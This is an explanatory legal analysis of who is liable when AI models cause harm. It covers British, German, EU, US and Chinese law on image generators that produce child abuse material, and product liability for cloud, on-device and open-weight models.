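OpenAI could test whether gpt-oss would answer dangerous biology questions by asking them, but a developer who tested an image model for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) the same way would commit a crime if the model produced it. British law forbids making, possessing or distributing abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and OpenAI faces the same obstacle under American law. Developers could therefore not test for the output they most wanted to prevent, only for related behavior such as whether a model refuses certain words or produces adult nudity.

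Biologists also use stand-ins, but they do so for safety, and a company with permission and a secure laboratory can go further. The law set the limit in child protection, and it applied equally to the developer, the outside researcher and the charity.

On its own, a new offence in Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 would have made this worse. It bans adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator optimised to make child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Such models had been legal to own, although the images they made were not. The offence alone would also have criminalised anyone who kept one to study it.

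The Act therefore includes a "technology testing defence", which lets a minister permit particular organisations to possess these generators for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what they can do so as to prevent future crimes. When the government proposed the change in November 2025, it had in mind AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences.

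Nobody can use the defence until a minister grants permission, and the factsheet, published in May 2026, names no organisation that has it. Testing a generator properly means producing images, so a permission that covered only possessing the model would be of little use. Permission under British law also does not protect an employee in California, so an American developer would have to arrange its tests in Britain or leave them to somebody there.

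Lawful testing is most valuable to developers who publish weights. The developer of an open-weight image model has to find a weakness before release, while a cloud company can block one it missed once the first abusive picture appears.

### What outsiders can find and fix

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a model also makes it safer, because many more people can look for its faults. Much of the evidence in this field supports them. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Jin and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could test their method on Google's Gemma because Google had published the weights. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models together, so that anyone can compare the two, which differ mainly in their training data.

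Outsiders can find some safety problems in a cloud model without its weights, as the testers who noticed GPT-4o's flattery did with only ordinary access. But ordinary access doesn't show whether a dangerous ability is gone or the model is only refusing to use it. Testing that requires fine-tuning the model to see whether the ability comes back. A developer who keeps the weights has to do this itself or let someone else do it, and the public then depends on the developer's account of the results, as it did for o3. By contrast, outsiders could measure the weaknesses of Apple's NeuralHash because they had a copy to run.

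A fault in an open model is harder to fix than to find. Anyone can train a safer version and publish it, and a bank or hospital that runs the model will probably want it, but the people most likely to do harm can keep the old one. A cloud developer can update its model for all users without their cooperation.

The safety argument for openness has so far been weakest for CSAM, because offenders could modify open image models at home while the law prevented researchers and charities from testing them directly. If British ministers use their new power, some outsiders will be able to test published models, tell repositories which ones produce abuse images, and show developers what went wrong before they train their next model.

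## Can the publisher of downloadable weights be liable for what users make with them?

When someone makes abuse images at home with a downloaded model, the model's publisher can't see the images or stop them from making more. Courts have hardly considered whether the publisher can still be liable. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, knew of no criminal case against the provider of a generative model, so they examined how German law would treat a hypothetical one. Two computer scientists wrote the scenario. Two public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed it separately, then resolved their differences. The team changed one property of the scenario at a time to see what difference it made.

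### The user alone with the model

In the starting scenario, a person in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model, runs it offline and deliberately makes realistic abuse images. The user commits the main offence, under section 184b of the German Criminal Code. The publisher may be an accomplice for supplying the model. German criminal law punishes only human beings, so if a company published the model, the accused would be the company's legal representative, not the engineers who built the model.

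An accomplice must act intentionally, so carelessness is not enough. But German law also recognises conditional intent, where someone sees that a crime may result and accepts it. Prosecutors would have to infer this acceptance from the publisher's conduct. In the starting scenario, the publisher used state-of-the-art safeguards during training. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think complicity is unlikely if such safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. If the safeguards were poor or missing, a prosecutor could argue that the publisher knowingly accepted the risk.

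| Change to the scenario | Effect for the person responsible for the model |
|---|---|
| Someone else fine-tunes the model | Liability moves mainly to whoever changed it last; the original developer is harder to reach but not immune |
| The model's stated purpose includes nudity | Intent is easier to prove |
| The model makes only cartoon-like pictures | Users who don't mean to spread them commit no crime, but the publisher can't know which users those are |
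| The terms of use forbid abuse images | No protection, and the ban may show that the publisher foresaw them |
| An app or online service offers the model | The operator may learn of misuse and then has to act |
| The service stores requests and pictures | The host's protection in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act applies until the operator knows of illegal content and fails to remove it |
| The operator sells users' histories | An operator who knows that they contain abuse images may become a main offender, as a distributor |
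| The servers are abroad | No protection, because Germany can prosecute this crime wherever it happens |

The warning about terms of use is the least convincing of these. A ban shows that the publisher foresaw abuse, but that is easy to prove without one. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that technically experienced people can hardly trust that nobody will misuse an image model. Conditional intent also requires that the publisher accepted the abuse, and a ban is some evidence that it did not. That evidence is much weaker if the publisher did nothing else to prevent abuse.

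The third party who fine-tunes a model matters more in practice. When someone offers an add-on file on the dark web for the declared purpose of making abuse images, their intent is obvious. The developer of the original model is a step further from the crime. Still, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that researchers may face liability for a model that others modify and republish.

### Judged once, or at every request

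Safeguards improve over time, so a court would need to know which date to judge them by. On the German reading, that is the date when the user gains technical access to the model.

The publisher of a standalone download stops helping the user once the file arrives, and it can't add a safeguard developed a month later to that copy. The operator of a hosted model helps again each time it runs the model, and before each request it could have improved the filter or closed the account. The same reasoning applies to any model that its provider can still reach and update, which would include many models that companies ship on phones.

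In either case, what matters is the date of each download, not the release date. Suppose a publisher releases an image model with the best safeguards of 2024. One person downloads it that week, and another downloads it in 2026, when better safeguards are standard. The publisher may be innocent in the first download but not in the second. A publisher who leaves an old model online therefore takes on a new risk with each download. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that this is awkward for researchers who deposit models in permanent archives, where nobody can change the files. They recommend that archives allow removal in such cases.

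A model can stay available after its publisher removes it. After Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5, other people uploaded it again. Someone who downloads one of those copies gets it from the new uploader, and a court would have to weigh the uploader's contribution separately from Runway's.

It is also unclear what "state of the art" means for downloadable weights, since users can remove the filters and refusals. On a lenient view, a publisher only has to do what the most careful publishers do. A stricter prosecutor could argue that a safeguard anyone can remove in an afternoon doesn't lower the risk to a tolerable level, however common it is. On that view, leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be the only measure that counts. The German study recommends clean training data and training the model to refuse, but it does not say which view a court would take.

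### Does hosting lower the risk?

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise providers to host their models rather than publish them for download. A host can find out about abuse, update its safeguards and, if nothing else works, switch the model off. This advice is sound for preventing abuse, but less clearly so for avoiding prosecution.

A host has to keep its safeguards current for as long as the service runs, because a court could examine any request. If it learns of specific crimes, it must act promptly. Storing pictures, letting users share them and selling data can each lead to further offences. If the host rejects a countermeasure as too expensive, prosecutors could use that decision as evidence of intent. The publisher of a carefully protected model has none of these problems with copies that people have already downloaded, and will rarely hear of any particular crime.

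Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, see a similar incentive in American tort law, which governs compensation for harm. Open licences disclaim all liability, and the publisher can argue that it no longer controlled what happened. Victims also struggle to trace the harm to one person in a chain of developers and modifiers. They conclude that the most irreversible kind of release "may carry the least legal risk". Developers who publish safety tests or operating records, by contrast, create evidence that a plaintiff can use against them.

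Publishing weights does not keep a publisher as ignorant of misuse as this suggests. A publisher who reads in the news that offenders favour its model, and leaves the download page up, knows a good deal about how people may use later downloads. According to the German study, a provider may similarly know about misuse from outside sources or its own expertise without seeing any requests. The publisher's advantage is limited to past downloads.

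Hosting probably lowers the legal risk for a company that watches its service and acts on what it finds, and raises it for one that does not. For example, once reports appeared that Grok was producing sexualised pictures of apparent children, a German prosecutor could have asked, for every later request, whether the operators had accepted the risk of producing more. If the operator ran a sealed cloud service, a court would also have to decide whether it was sealed as a careful design choice or to avoid knowing how people used it.

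Much of this is a forecast by four lawyers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that a conviction would require a prosecutor to see the publisher's conduct as aiding the crime and judges to agree. But Germany has a loose precedent. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because the internet provider's customers had accessed abuse images. A higher court overturned the judgment the next year, and German law did not fully settle the legal position of internet providers until 2007.

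### Britain's offence covers the tool itself

A German prosecutor would have to show that a user committed a crime and that the publisher helped. Britain's Parliament has instead made some image generators illegal in themselves, whether or not anyone has made an image with them. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans possessing and supplying them. Its official text also covers anyone who makes or adapts a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or for "facilitating" their creation.

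A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The offence therefore covers a generator whether it is a file of weights on a laptop or a model on a server that customers use without receiving a copy.

The section applies to companies as well as people. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. British citizens and British companies can also commit the offence abroad, so a London firm could not avoid liability by training the model on foreign servers.

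Parliament has passed the offence, but under the Act's commencement rules a minister has to bring section 72 into force by regulations. In late August 2026 the UK government's legislation website still marked the section "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Until it takes effect, British police can prosecute people for the images but not simply for having the generator.

According to the UK government's factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images. The section itself contains no such exemption, so developers of general image models have to rely on the words "made or adapted for use for creating". The natural reading seems to be that a model built to draw anything was not made for creating abuse images, even if it can create them. That reading agrees with the factsheet, but a factsheet does not bind a court, and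 "facilitating" is a broad word.

### A repository, a fine-tuner and a host

A repository with thousands of uploads might store a file that someone has trained on abuse images. The Act protects internet services that store information provided by a user, as long as the user is not acting under the service's authority or control. The repository commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when it arrived and removed it promptly on finding out. This rule closely resembles the EU's rule for hosts, and it doesn't require the repository to test what people upload.

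A complaint can end that protection only if it gives the repository knowledge that the file is a generator of the forbidden kind. In a footnote, Nobel and colleagues cite a December 2024 post in which David Evan Harris reported that Hugging Face refused to remove projects known to be built on datasets containing a lot of abuse material. Even if that is accurate, the British offence would not necessarily apply, because the Act's test is what the model is for, and a developer who trained an ordinary image model on a contaminated dataset did not make it to produce abuse images. The offence would apply much more clearly to a site set up to trade generators made for that purpose. In Germany, such a site might also count as a criminal trading platform, an offence whose limits the courts have not yet defined.

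The fine-tuner has the least protection. Someone who trains a model on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child in order to make such images, has adapted it for the forbidden use. The Act gives a defence to people who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what they possessed or supplied, but that defence does not cover making or adapting.

A person who fine-tunes a model to produce adult pornography is in a less certain position. That training may make abuse images easier to produce, but the offence probably does not apply if the fine-tuner did not intend this. However, separate new offences cover tools that make fake intimate pictures of people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (15 October 2026) introduces police guidance on these offences.

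A third-party host that runs models for customers has a legal position between those of the repository and the fine-tuner. Suppose a customer uploads a fine-tuned file and pays the host to generate pictures with it. The Act protects the host's storage of the file, because a user provided it, but has no similar protection for running it, and a service can itself be an illegal generator. The host would probably have to use the general defence and prove that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the model was for. That is harder than the repository's position, where lack of knowledge is enough. If the host had picked the model and offered it in its catalogue, the storage protection would not apply, because no user provided the file.

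This reading gives hosts a reason to look at the models customers bring. A file's name, description and sample pictures might all give cause for suspicion. A user on a home computer has the same defence but, like a host, has few excuses for keeping such a model once its purpose is obvious.

### Do the weights contain what the model learned from?

Someone could also argue that publishing weights is unlawful because of what the file contains. The picture agency Getty Images made this argument against Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court case *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Getty dropped its claim about training, which had taken place outside Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs into the country by making the model available there.

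On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an "article" that a person imports. But she held that the weights of Stable Diffusion are not an infringing copy, because they do not store the photographs that the model learned from. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. A week after her judgment, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

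Getty did win a small part of its trade-mark claim, because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with imitations of its watermarks. For the first versions, Stability was liable only for pictures that people had made through its own online services, since other organisations had published the downloadable weights. The judge did not accept that users alone were responsible for the watermarks, because Stability had trained the model and users had no say in what it learned from.

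The copyright ruling concerns photographs that are legal to view, so it does not decide how criminal law treats a model trained on abuse images. But a court that reasoned the same way would find that the weights contain no abuse images, and that possessing them is not the same as possessing the images. Britain's new offence avoids this problem because prosecutors need to show what someone made or adapted the model for, not what the file contains.

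### Pictures that never leave the house

American law gives the user at home more protection than British law does. In the Seventh Circuit case *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors accuse a man of using Stable Diffusion to make realistic pictures of young children in sexual acts. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending some to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

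Three earlier Supreme Court decisions bear on the case. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for sexual images of real children, because those images harm the children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the court refused to treat images made without real children the same way. The government had argued there that virtual images encourage offenders and make it harder to prosecute people over real ones. The trial judge thought its arguments against Anderegg were substantially the same.

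On 25 August 2026 the appeals court sided with Anderegg on possession. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes the ruling as deliberately narrow. It protects private possession of AI-generated images that depict no real person and never leave the home. Judge John Lee seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents, which predate image generators. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age* (Calvert, 2026) also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. British law has no equivalent to *Stanley*, and possessing such images is a crime there even at home.

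Anderegg still faces the other charges. The ruling does little to protect the publisher of a model. Nobody can be an accomplice to lawful possession, but making the images may still be a crime. The ruling also doesn't cover pictures that use a real child's likeness, which many offenders want.

The ruling may matter more for the user's choice between a cloud service and a home computer. *Stanley* protects what people keep at home, and the Supreme Court has refused to extend it to receiving or transporting obscene material. A picture generated on a company's server has already been transported over the internet when it reaches the user. If the ruling survives, someone who runs open weights on a laptop at home could therefore have a constitutional defence that a cloud user making the same picture lacks, whatever the publisher's legal obligations.

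### Should free software get special treatment?

Publishers of open weights often give them away, and people have long assumed that those who share code for free should not be liable for the damage it does. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) traces how open-source software has largely escaped tort liability, helped by its licence terms, its volunteer spirit and the difficulty of suing scattered and sometimes anonymous contributors. Choi, a law professor, thinks free code should follow the rules for donated food and blood. At common law, someone who gives away tainted food can be liable even though it was a gift. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. The American federal statute on food donation, for instance, does not cover gross negligence.

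Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, applies the same reasoning to AI models. American courts once excused charities from liability for harm they caused but have largely abandoned that doctrine. Choi argues that special treatment for open-source AI revives it, and that people who give models away should still have to take reasonable care, even though doing so may do a great deal of good. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, likewise wants open models to meet the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research.

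The comparison with tainted food fits a dataset full of links to abuse images fairly well, because the fault was there before anyone downloaded the model and the publisher was best placed to find it. It fits less well when a sound model does harm only after a criminal has retrained it. That is closer to someone poisoning a donated meal, for which nobody holds the food bank responsible. Choi could reply that a publisher who knows how easily people retrain image models should take that into account, but a court would then have to decide how much misuse a careful publisher must prevent.

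Atkinson's exception for research has a different weakness. It might protect the people least able to pay damages, but it would not make their models safer. Stable Diffusion grew partly out of university research, and a downloader can misuse a laboratory's weights as easily as a company's.

Defenders of open models worry mostly about how liability would affect the people who publish them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes efforts in California, New York and several other states to make developers of advanced models liable when others misuse or modify them, and predicts that these reforms would discourage open development. Some proposals in Congress would make it a crime to upload, or even download, certain models. Nobel and colleagues are less opposed to liability but share part of the concern. A badly designed rule could leave the field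 to the richest firms, because they can pay for lawyers and insurance, while a single lawsuit can end a volunteer project.

Choi's standard of reasonable care partly addresses this concern, because courts expect less of a hobbyist than of a company with a safety department. But a careful volunteer still has to pay for the lawsuit before winning it. This is the defenders' best argument, and it supports a limited safe harbour for people who meet some basic standard, such as checking their training data for abuse images, but not a general exemption that would also cover Amazon or OpenAI.

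Ending the special treatment would also not guarantee that victims win. They would still have to show that a publisher's carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult after several people have modified a model. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold companies that host open models liable if the misuse was foreseeable and the host could have prevented it. A host is usually easier to find than an anonymous modifier, and it has control when the request is made. But host liability might make companies refuse to host open models at all, and it would not address models that people run at home.

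In the United States, the First Amendment may limit all of these ideas. In the 1990s a federal judge in California treated the source code of an encryption program as protected speech. An appeals court agreed but withdrew its opinion before a rehearing. Legal scholars disagree about whether weights, which are numbers that no person reads, get the same protection. If they do, a ban on models made to produce abuse images would be easier to defend in court than a duty on everyone who publishes weights.

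## What does a company still owe when its model runs on the customer's device?

Many people hurt by an AI assistant will have asked an honest question and followed a bad answer, with no crime or user-uploaded content involved. They would usually sue under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. In the EU, a new version of that law that covers AI applies from 9 December 2026.

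### Software becomes a product

Lawyers never agreed on whether the EU's 1985 product liability rules covered software supplied without a disc or a device. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles the question by including software in its definition of a product. Under Recital 13, this applies whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. The recital also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

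Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between the two, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), loss of property that the victim did not use only for work, or loss of data that the victim did not use for work at all. A breach of privacy does not count by itself, so a woman whose photograph someone turned into a fake nude would need a medically recognised illness before she could argue that the image editor was defective for lack of safeguards.

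Location affects how long the manufacturer remains responsible. Normally a manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. Under Article 11 of the directive, it loses that defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Article 4 defines control to include the ability to supply updates, which a cloud developer always has and a phone maker usually has. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but the manufacturer is liable if the lack of one left the product unsafe, unless the owner failed to install an update that the manufacturer had supplied.

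A company could try to reduce this exposure by giving up its power to update. That would help limit its responsibility for security holes that appear later, but it would help much less with wrong answers, because the weights that produce them are usually there from the first day.

Continuing control also weakens the "development risk" defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer still controls the product after selling it, the defence also depends on knowledge gained since the sale. A cloud developer therefore can't rely on what researchers knew at launch if they have since learned how to find the fault.

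### How many countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and most governments were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along and aiming to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Some of the drafts have probably become law since.

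In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges there have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ in places. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. An AI company that argues that a model's mistake was undiscoverable could therefore win in Germany and lose in Finland over the same phone.

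The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, after a corrigendum moved the start date one day earlier. Products already on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules. But a software update can bring an older product under the new rules, because Recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the modification. Broadly, a change is substantial if the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates or increases a hazard. Replacing the whole model behind an assistant might qualify, but correcting a menu would not.

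### A wrong medicine dose

Suppose a parent gives an assistant a toddler's weight and the strength of a fever syrup, and asks how much to give the child. The assistant calculates as if the syrup were half its actual strength, so its answer is twice the right dose. After three days on that dose, the child is in hospital with liver damage.

The company would first reply that it supplied only information. Recital 13 does exclude information, such as the content of e-books and media files. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a similar dispute under the old rules. The Austrian newspaper *Krone* had printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the tip had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

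In *Krone*, a newspaper printed advice that a person had written, and nothing was wrong with the physical newspaper. The assistant calculated the dose by running, which probably matters because Recital 13 treats software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that follows. The argument that the assistant only supplied information would be stronger if it had merely displayed a leaflet that was already wrong. No court has yet drawn this distinction for a chatbot.

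Even if the answer counts as the product's behaviour, one mistake may not prove a defect, because every model makes some. A court would ask what safety people may expect from this kind of product, given how the company presents it. People can expect more from an app sold for calculating children's doses than from a general chatbot. Such an app would probably also be a medical device under EU law, and a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. A company can't avoid liability for a general assistant by adding "check with a doctor" to every answer, since under Recital 31 warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 15 also bars the company from excluding liability in its terms of use.

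When the model runs in the cloud and the parent used the developer's own chatbot, the developer is the manufacturer. If the parent used another company's health app that sends questions to the developer's cloud API, the app company is the manufacturer of the app and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If the component was defective, the family can claim the full amount from either company. If the developer is outside the EU, the family can also claim against its importer or, if it has one, its authorised representative in the EU.

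When a phone ships with a model that runs on the device, the phone maker is liable for both the phone and the model it chose to include. If another company supplied the model, both companies may be liable.

Suppose the phone maker had found the flaw and issued an update that the parent never installed. The maker could argue that the missing update was beyond its control, but the flaw was already there when it sold the phone. A court may also reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault, for instance by neglecting updates. Here the injured person is the child, and the directive's wording seems to make the parent a third party. Under Article 13, a third party's carelessness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

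**Free weights that the parent downloads.** Under Article 2, the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". If a university laboratory or a hobbyist published the model, the family has no claim against them under these rules. The family is also unlikely to find anyone else to hold liable, because the parent chose, installed and ran the model.

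When a company publishes the weights, the result is much less clear. A product can be on the market even if it is free, and Recital 14 treats software as commercial when people pay for it with money or, in most cases, with personal data. Uploading software to an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market unless it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", so the question is still whether the release was commercial. A court could easily find that Amazon's release of Ergo was, because Amazon sells computing to the customers it released Ergo for. That would be harder to find for a company that releases an old research model and sells nothing connected with it. The licence also matters because Recital 14 describes software that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute, and some "open" models limit who may use them.

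A commercial publisher could also argue that a file of weights is inert until somebody runs it, like "the mere source code of software", which Recital 13 excludes along with other information. The comparison is weak, because people read source code, while weights are closer to the finished program. A better argument is that weights come without an interface and are meant mainly for people with technical skill, so the public may be entitled to expect less of them than of an assistant on a phone.

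The publisher's duty to update is also not fully settled. The publisher can't reach a copy on someone's laptop, but it can post a corrected version, and the test in Article 4 is only whether it has the ability to "supply" updates. On a broad reading, a commercial publisher that knows about a dangerous flaw may be liable if it posts no fix. Once it has posted one, installing it is up to the user.

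**Free weights inside a paid app.** Recital 15 covers almost exactly this case. If a company builds non-commercial free software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteer who wrote it is not. This holds even if one person made the app, charges two euros for it and never changed the weights. Small software firms get only limited protection. A larger manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree by contract not to recover from them what it pays victims, but this doesn't affect the victims' own claims.

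| Version | Who is liable under the directive | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | The developer, and any company whose app uses its model | Whether a wrong answer is a defect |
| Shipped on-device model | The phone maker, and the model's supplier if that is another company | The same, and the effect of an update nobody installed |
| Free weights the user downloads | Nobody, if the publisher acted outside commerce; possibly a company that published them for business | What counts as commercial, and what safety people may expect from bare weights |
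| Free weights inside a paid app | The app maker; the publisher too if it acted commercially | Whether a wrong answer is a defect |

The table omits third-party hosts that run free weights for a fee because the definitions fit them badly. A host that sells the assistant under its own brand presents itself as the manufacturer and is liable as one. A host that openly resells someone else's model may be only a distributor, and a distributor is liable if it doesn't name a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU within a month of the victim's request. If the model came from a volunteer outside the EU, the host might have nobody to name.

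Running a model on a device can change who holds the evidence. Under Article 9, a defendant must hand over relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. A cloud developer may have the conversation in its logs. A phone maker that keeps no logs has nothing to hand over, so it is not refusing. But the conversation may still be on the parent's phone, along with the weights, so an expert can put the same question to the same model many times and count the wrong answers. If the science is still too complex to prove a defect, a court can accept that one was likely, and Recital 48 mentions machine learning as an example of such complexity.

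### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets duties that authorities enforce with fines, but it does not provide compensation for injured people. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so injured people have to rely on product liability and ordinary national law.

The Act applies to companies, wherever they are based, that place an AI system or a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. As under the Product Liability Directive, this means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. Recital 97 lists ways to do this with a model, including an API, a direct download and a physical copy. A company that builds its own model into a phone assistant has normally placed both the model and the assistant on the market.

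Some models on phones may be too small to count as general-purpose. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about 10^23 arithmetic operations in training, for models that generate text, speech, images or video. Apple's standard on-device model has 3 billion weights, according to *iPhone国行AI快来了，苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model of that size would cross the threshold after about 5.6 trillion tokens, which is feasible for a large company. The models that O'Brien and colleagues built to test data filtering would fall well short.

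The maker of a general-purpose model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. None of these duties requires monitoring users, so they are about as demanding for a developer whose model runs on users' devices as for one whose model runs in the cloud.

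Publishers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties but still owe the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and allow anyone to use, change and pass on the model. The Commission's guidelines also exclude models the publisher charges for in some way.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Reporting is harder for a developer that publishes its weights, because it can't find incidents in its own records as a cloud developer can. It depends on the news and on what hosts choose to tell it.

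Someone who fine-tunes a published model can become the provider of a new one, but the Commission's rule of thumb sets the threshold at a third of the computing that went into the original. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, so a modification can remove a safeguard and still fall far below that threshold. The person who makes it has no duties as a model provider, although other rules may apply to what they do with the modified model.

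The Act's 2026 amendment covers some of those people. In May, after the Grok scandal, Parliament and the Council agreed to prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to marketing a system for that purpose, marketing one without reasonable safeguards against it, and using one to make such material. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maker of an image editor that runs on a phone can comply by using good training data and a filter that refuses such requests, without seeing any of the user's pictures.

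Open-source status is no defence, because the Act's exemption for free AI systems does not cover prohibited practices. But the ban applies to systems, and under Recital 97 a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The publisher of a bare file of weights can therefore argue that it never supplied a system, while a website that adds a page with an upload button to the same model clearly has supplied one. This distinction is weak in practice, because a skilled person can add an interface in an afternoon.

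### American product law

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is an American version of the horseradish case. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when picking wild mushrooms, ate them and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. It accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. A dosing assistant is arguably closer to the chart than to the encyclopedia.

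Courts in recent chatbot cases have moved toward allowing product claims about design. The judge in *Garcia* allowed such claims against Character Technologies to the extent that they concerned the design of the app and not the ideas in its conversations. This approach suits on-device models because the design ships with the product, so a plaintiff can challenge it without server logs. It is less useful against a single false statement, which the company will argue is speech.

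The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Companies that deploy another firm's system would also be liable in some cases, such as when they substantially change it. A narrower California law, in effect since January 2026, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

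Released weights fit American product law poorly. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by scholars and judges, imposes liability on those in the business of selling or distributing products. A company's free sample can count, but a hobbyist's upload hardly does. It also defines products mainly as tangible things distributed commercially, though courts can extend the definition to similar items. The supplier of a component is usually liable only if the component itself was defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. A publisher of general-purpose weights normally takes no such part and doesn't know whether the next user will build a dosing app or a word game.

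These rules support the view of Nobel and colleagues that publishing weights irreversibly may carry little legal risk. Choi's argument from donated food suggests that ordinary negligence is the better route, because it does not depend on a sale. In the dose example, a negligence claim would at least let the family ask a commercial publisher questions such as whether it ever tested the model on medicines. The family would still have to show that such a test would have prevented the injury.

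EU and US law differ most when a paid app contains a free model. An EU victim can claim compensation from the app maker without proving fault, while a US victim may first have to persuade a court that the app is a product.

### China treats the phone as a public service

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They settle a question Western courts are still debating, whether the provider is a host or an author, by making it responsible as a producer of online content. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The technical standard for that assessment, as published in 2024, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90%.

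These rules do not depend on where the model runs. On 15 July 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that seven generative AI services running on phones had completed registration under the Measures (张, 2026, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*). One was Apple Intelligence, the AI features on recent iPhones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) lists the other companies as Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia, and reports that the regulator had never before cleared models made specifically for smartphones.

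A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and tell the authorities, but a company that never sees the answers its model gives on a phone will rarely discover any. The regulator therefore has to rely on checks before launch and on filters installed on the phone. Someone who downloads open weights and runs them at home offers no service to the public, so the Measures don't seem to apply to them.

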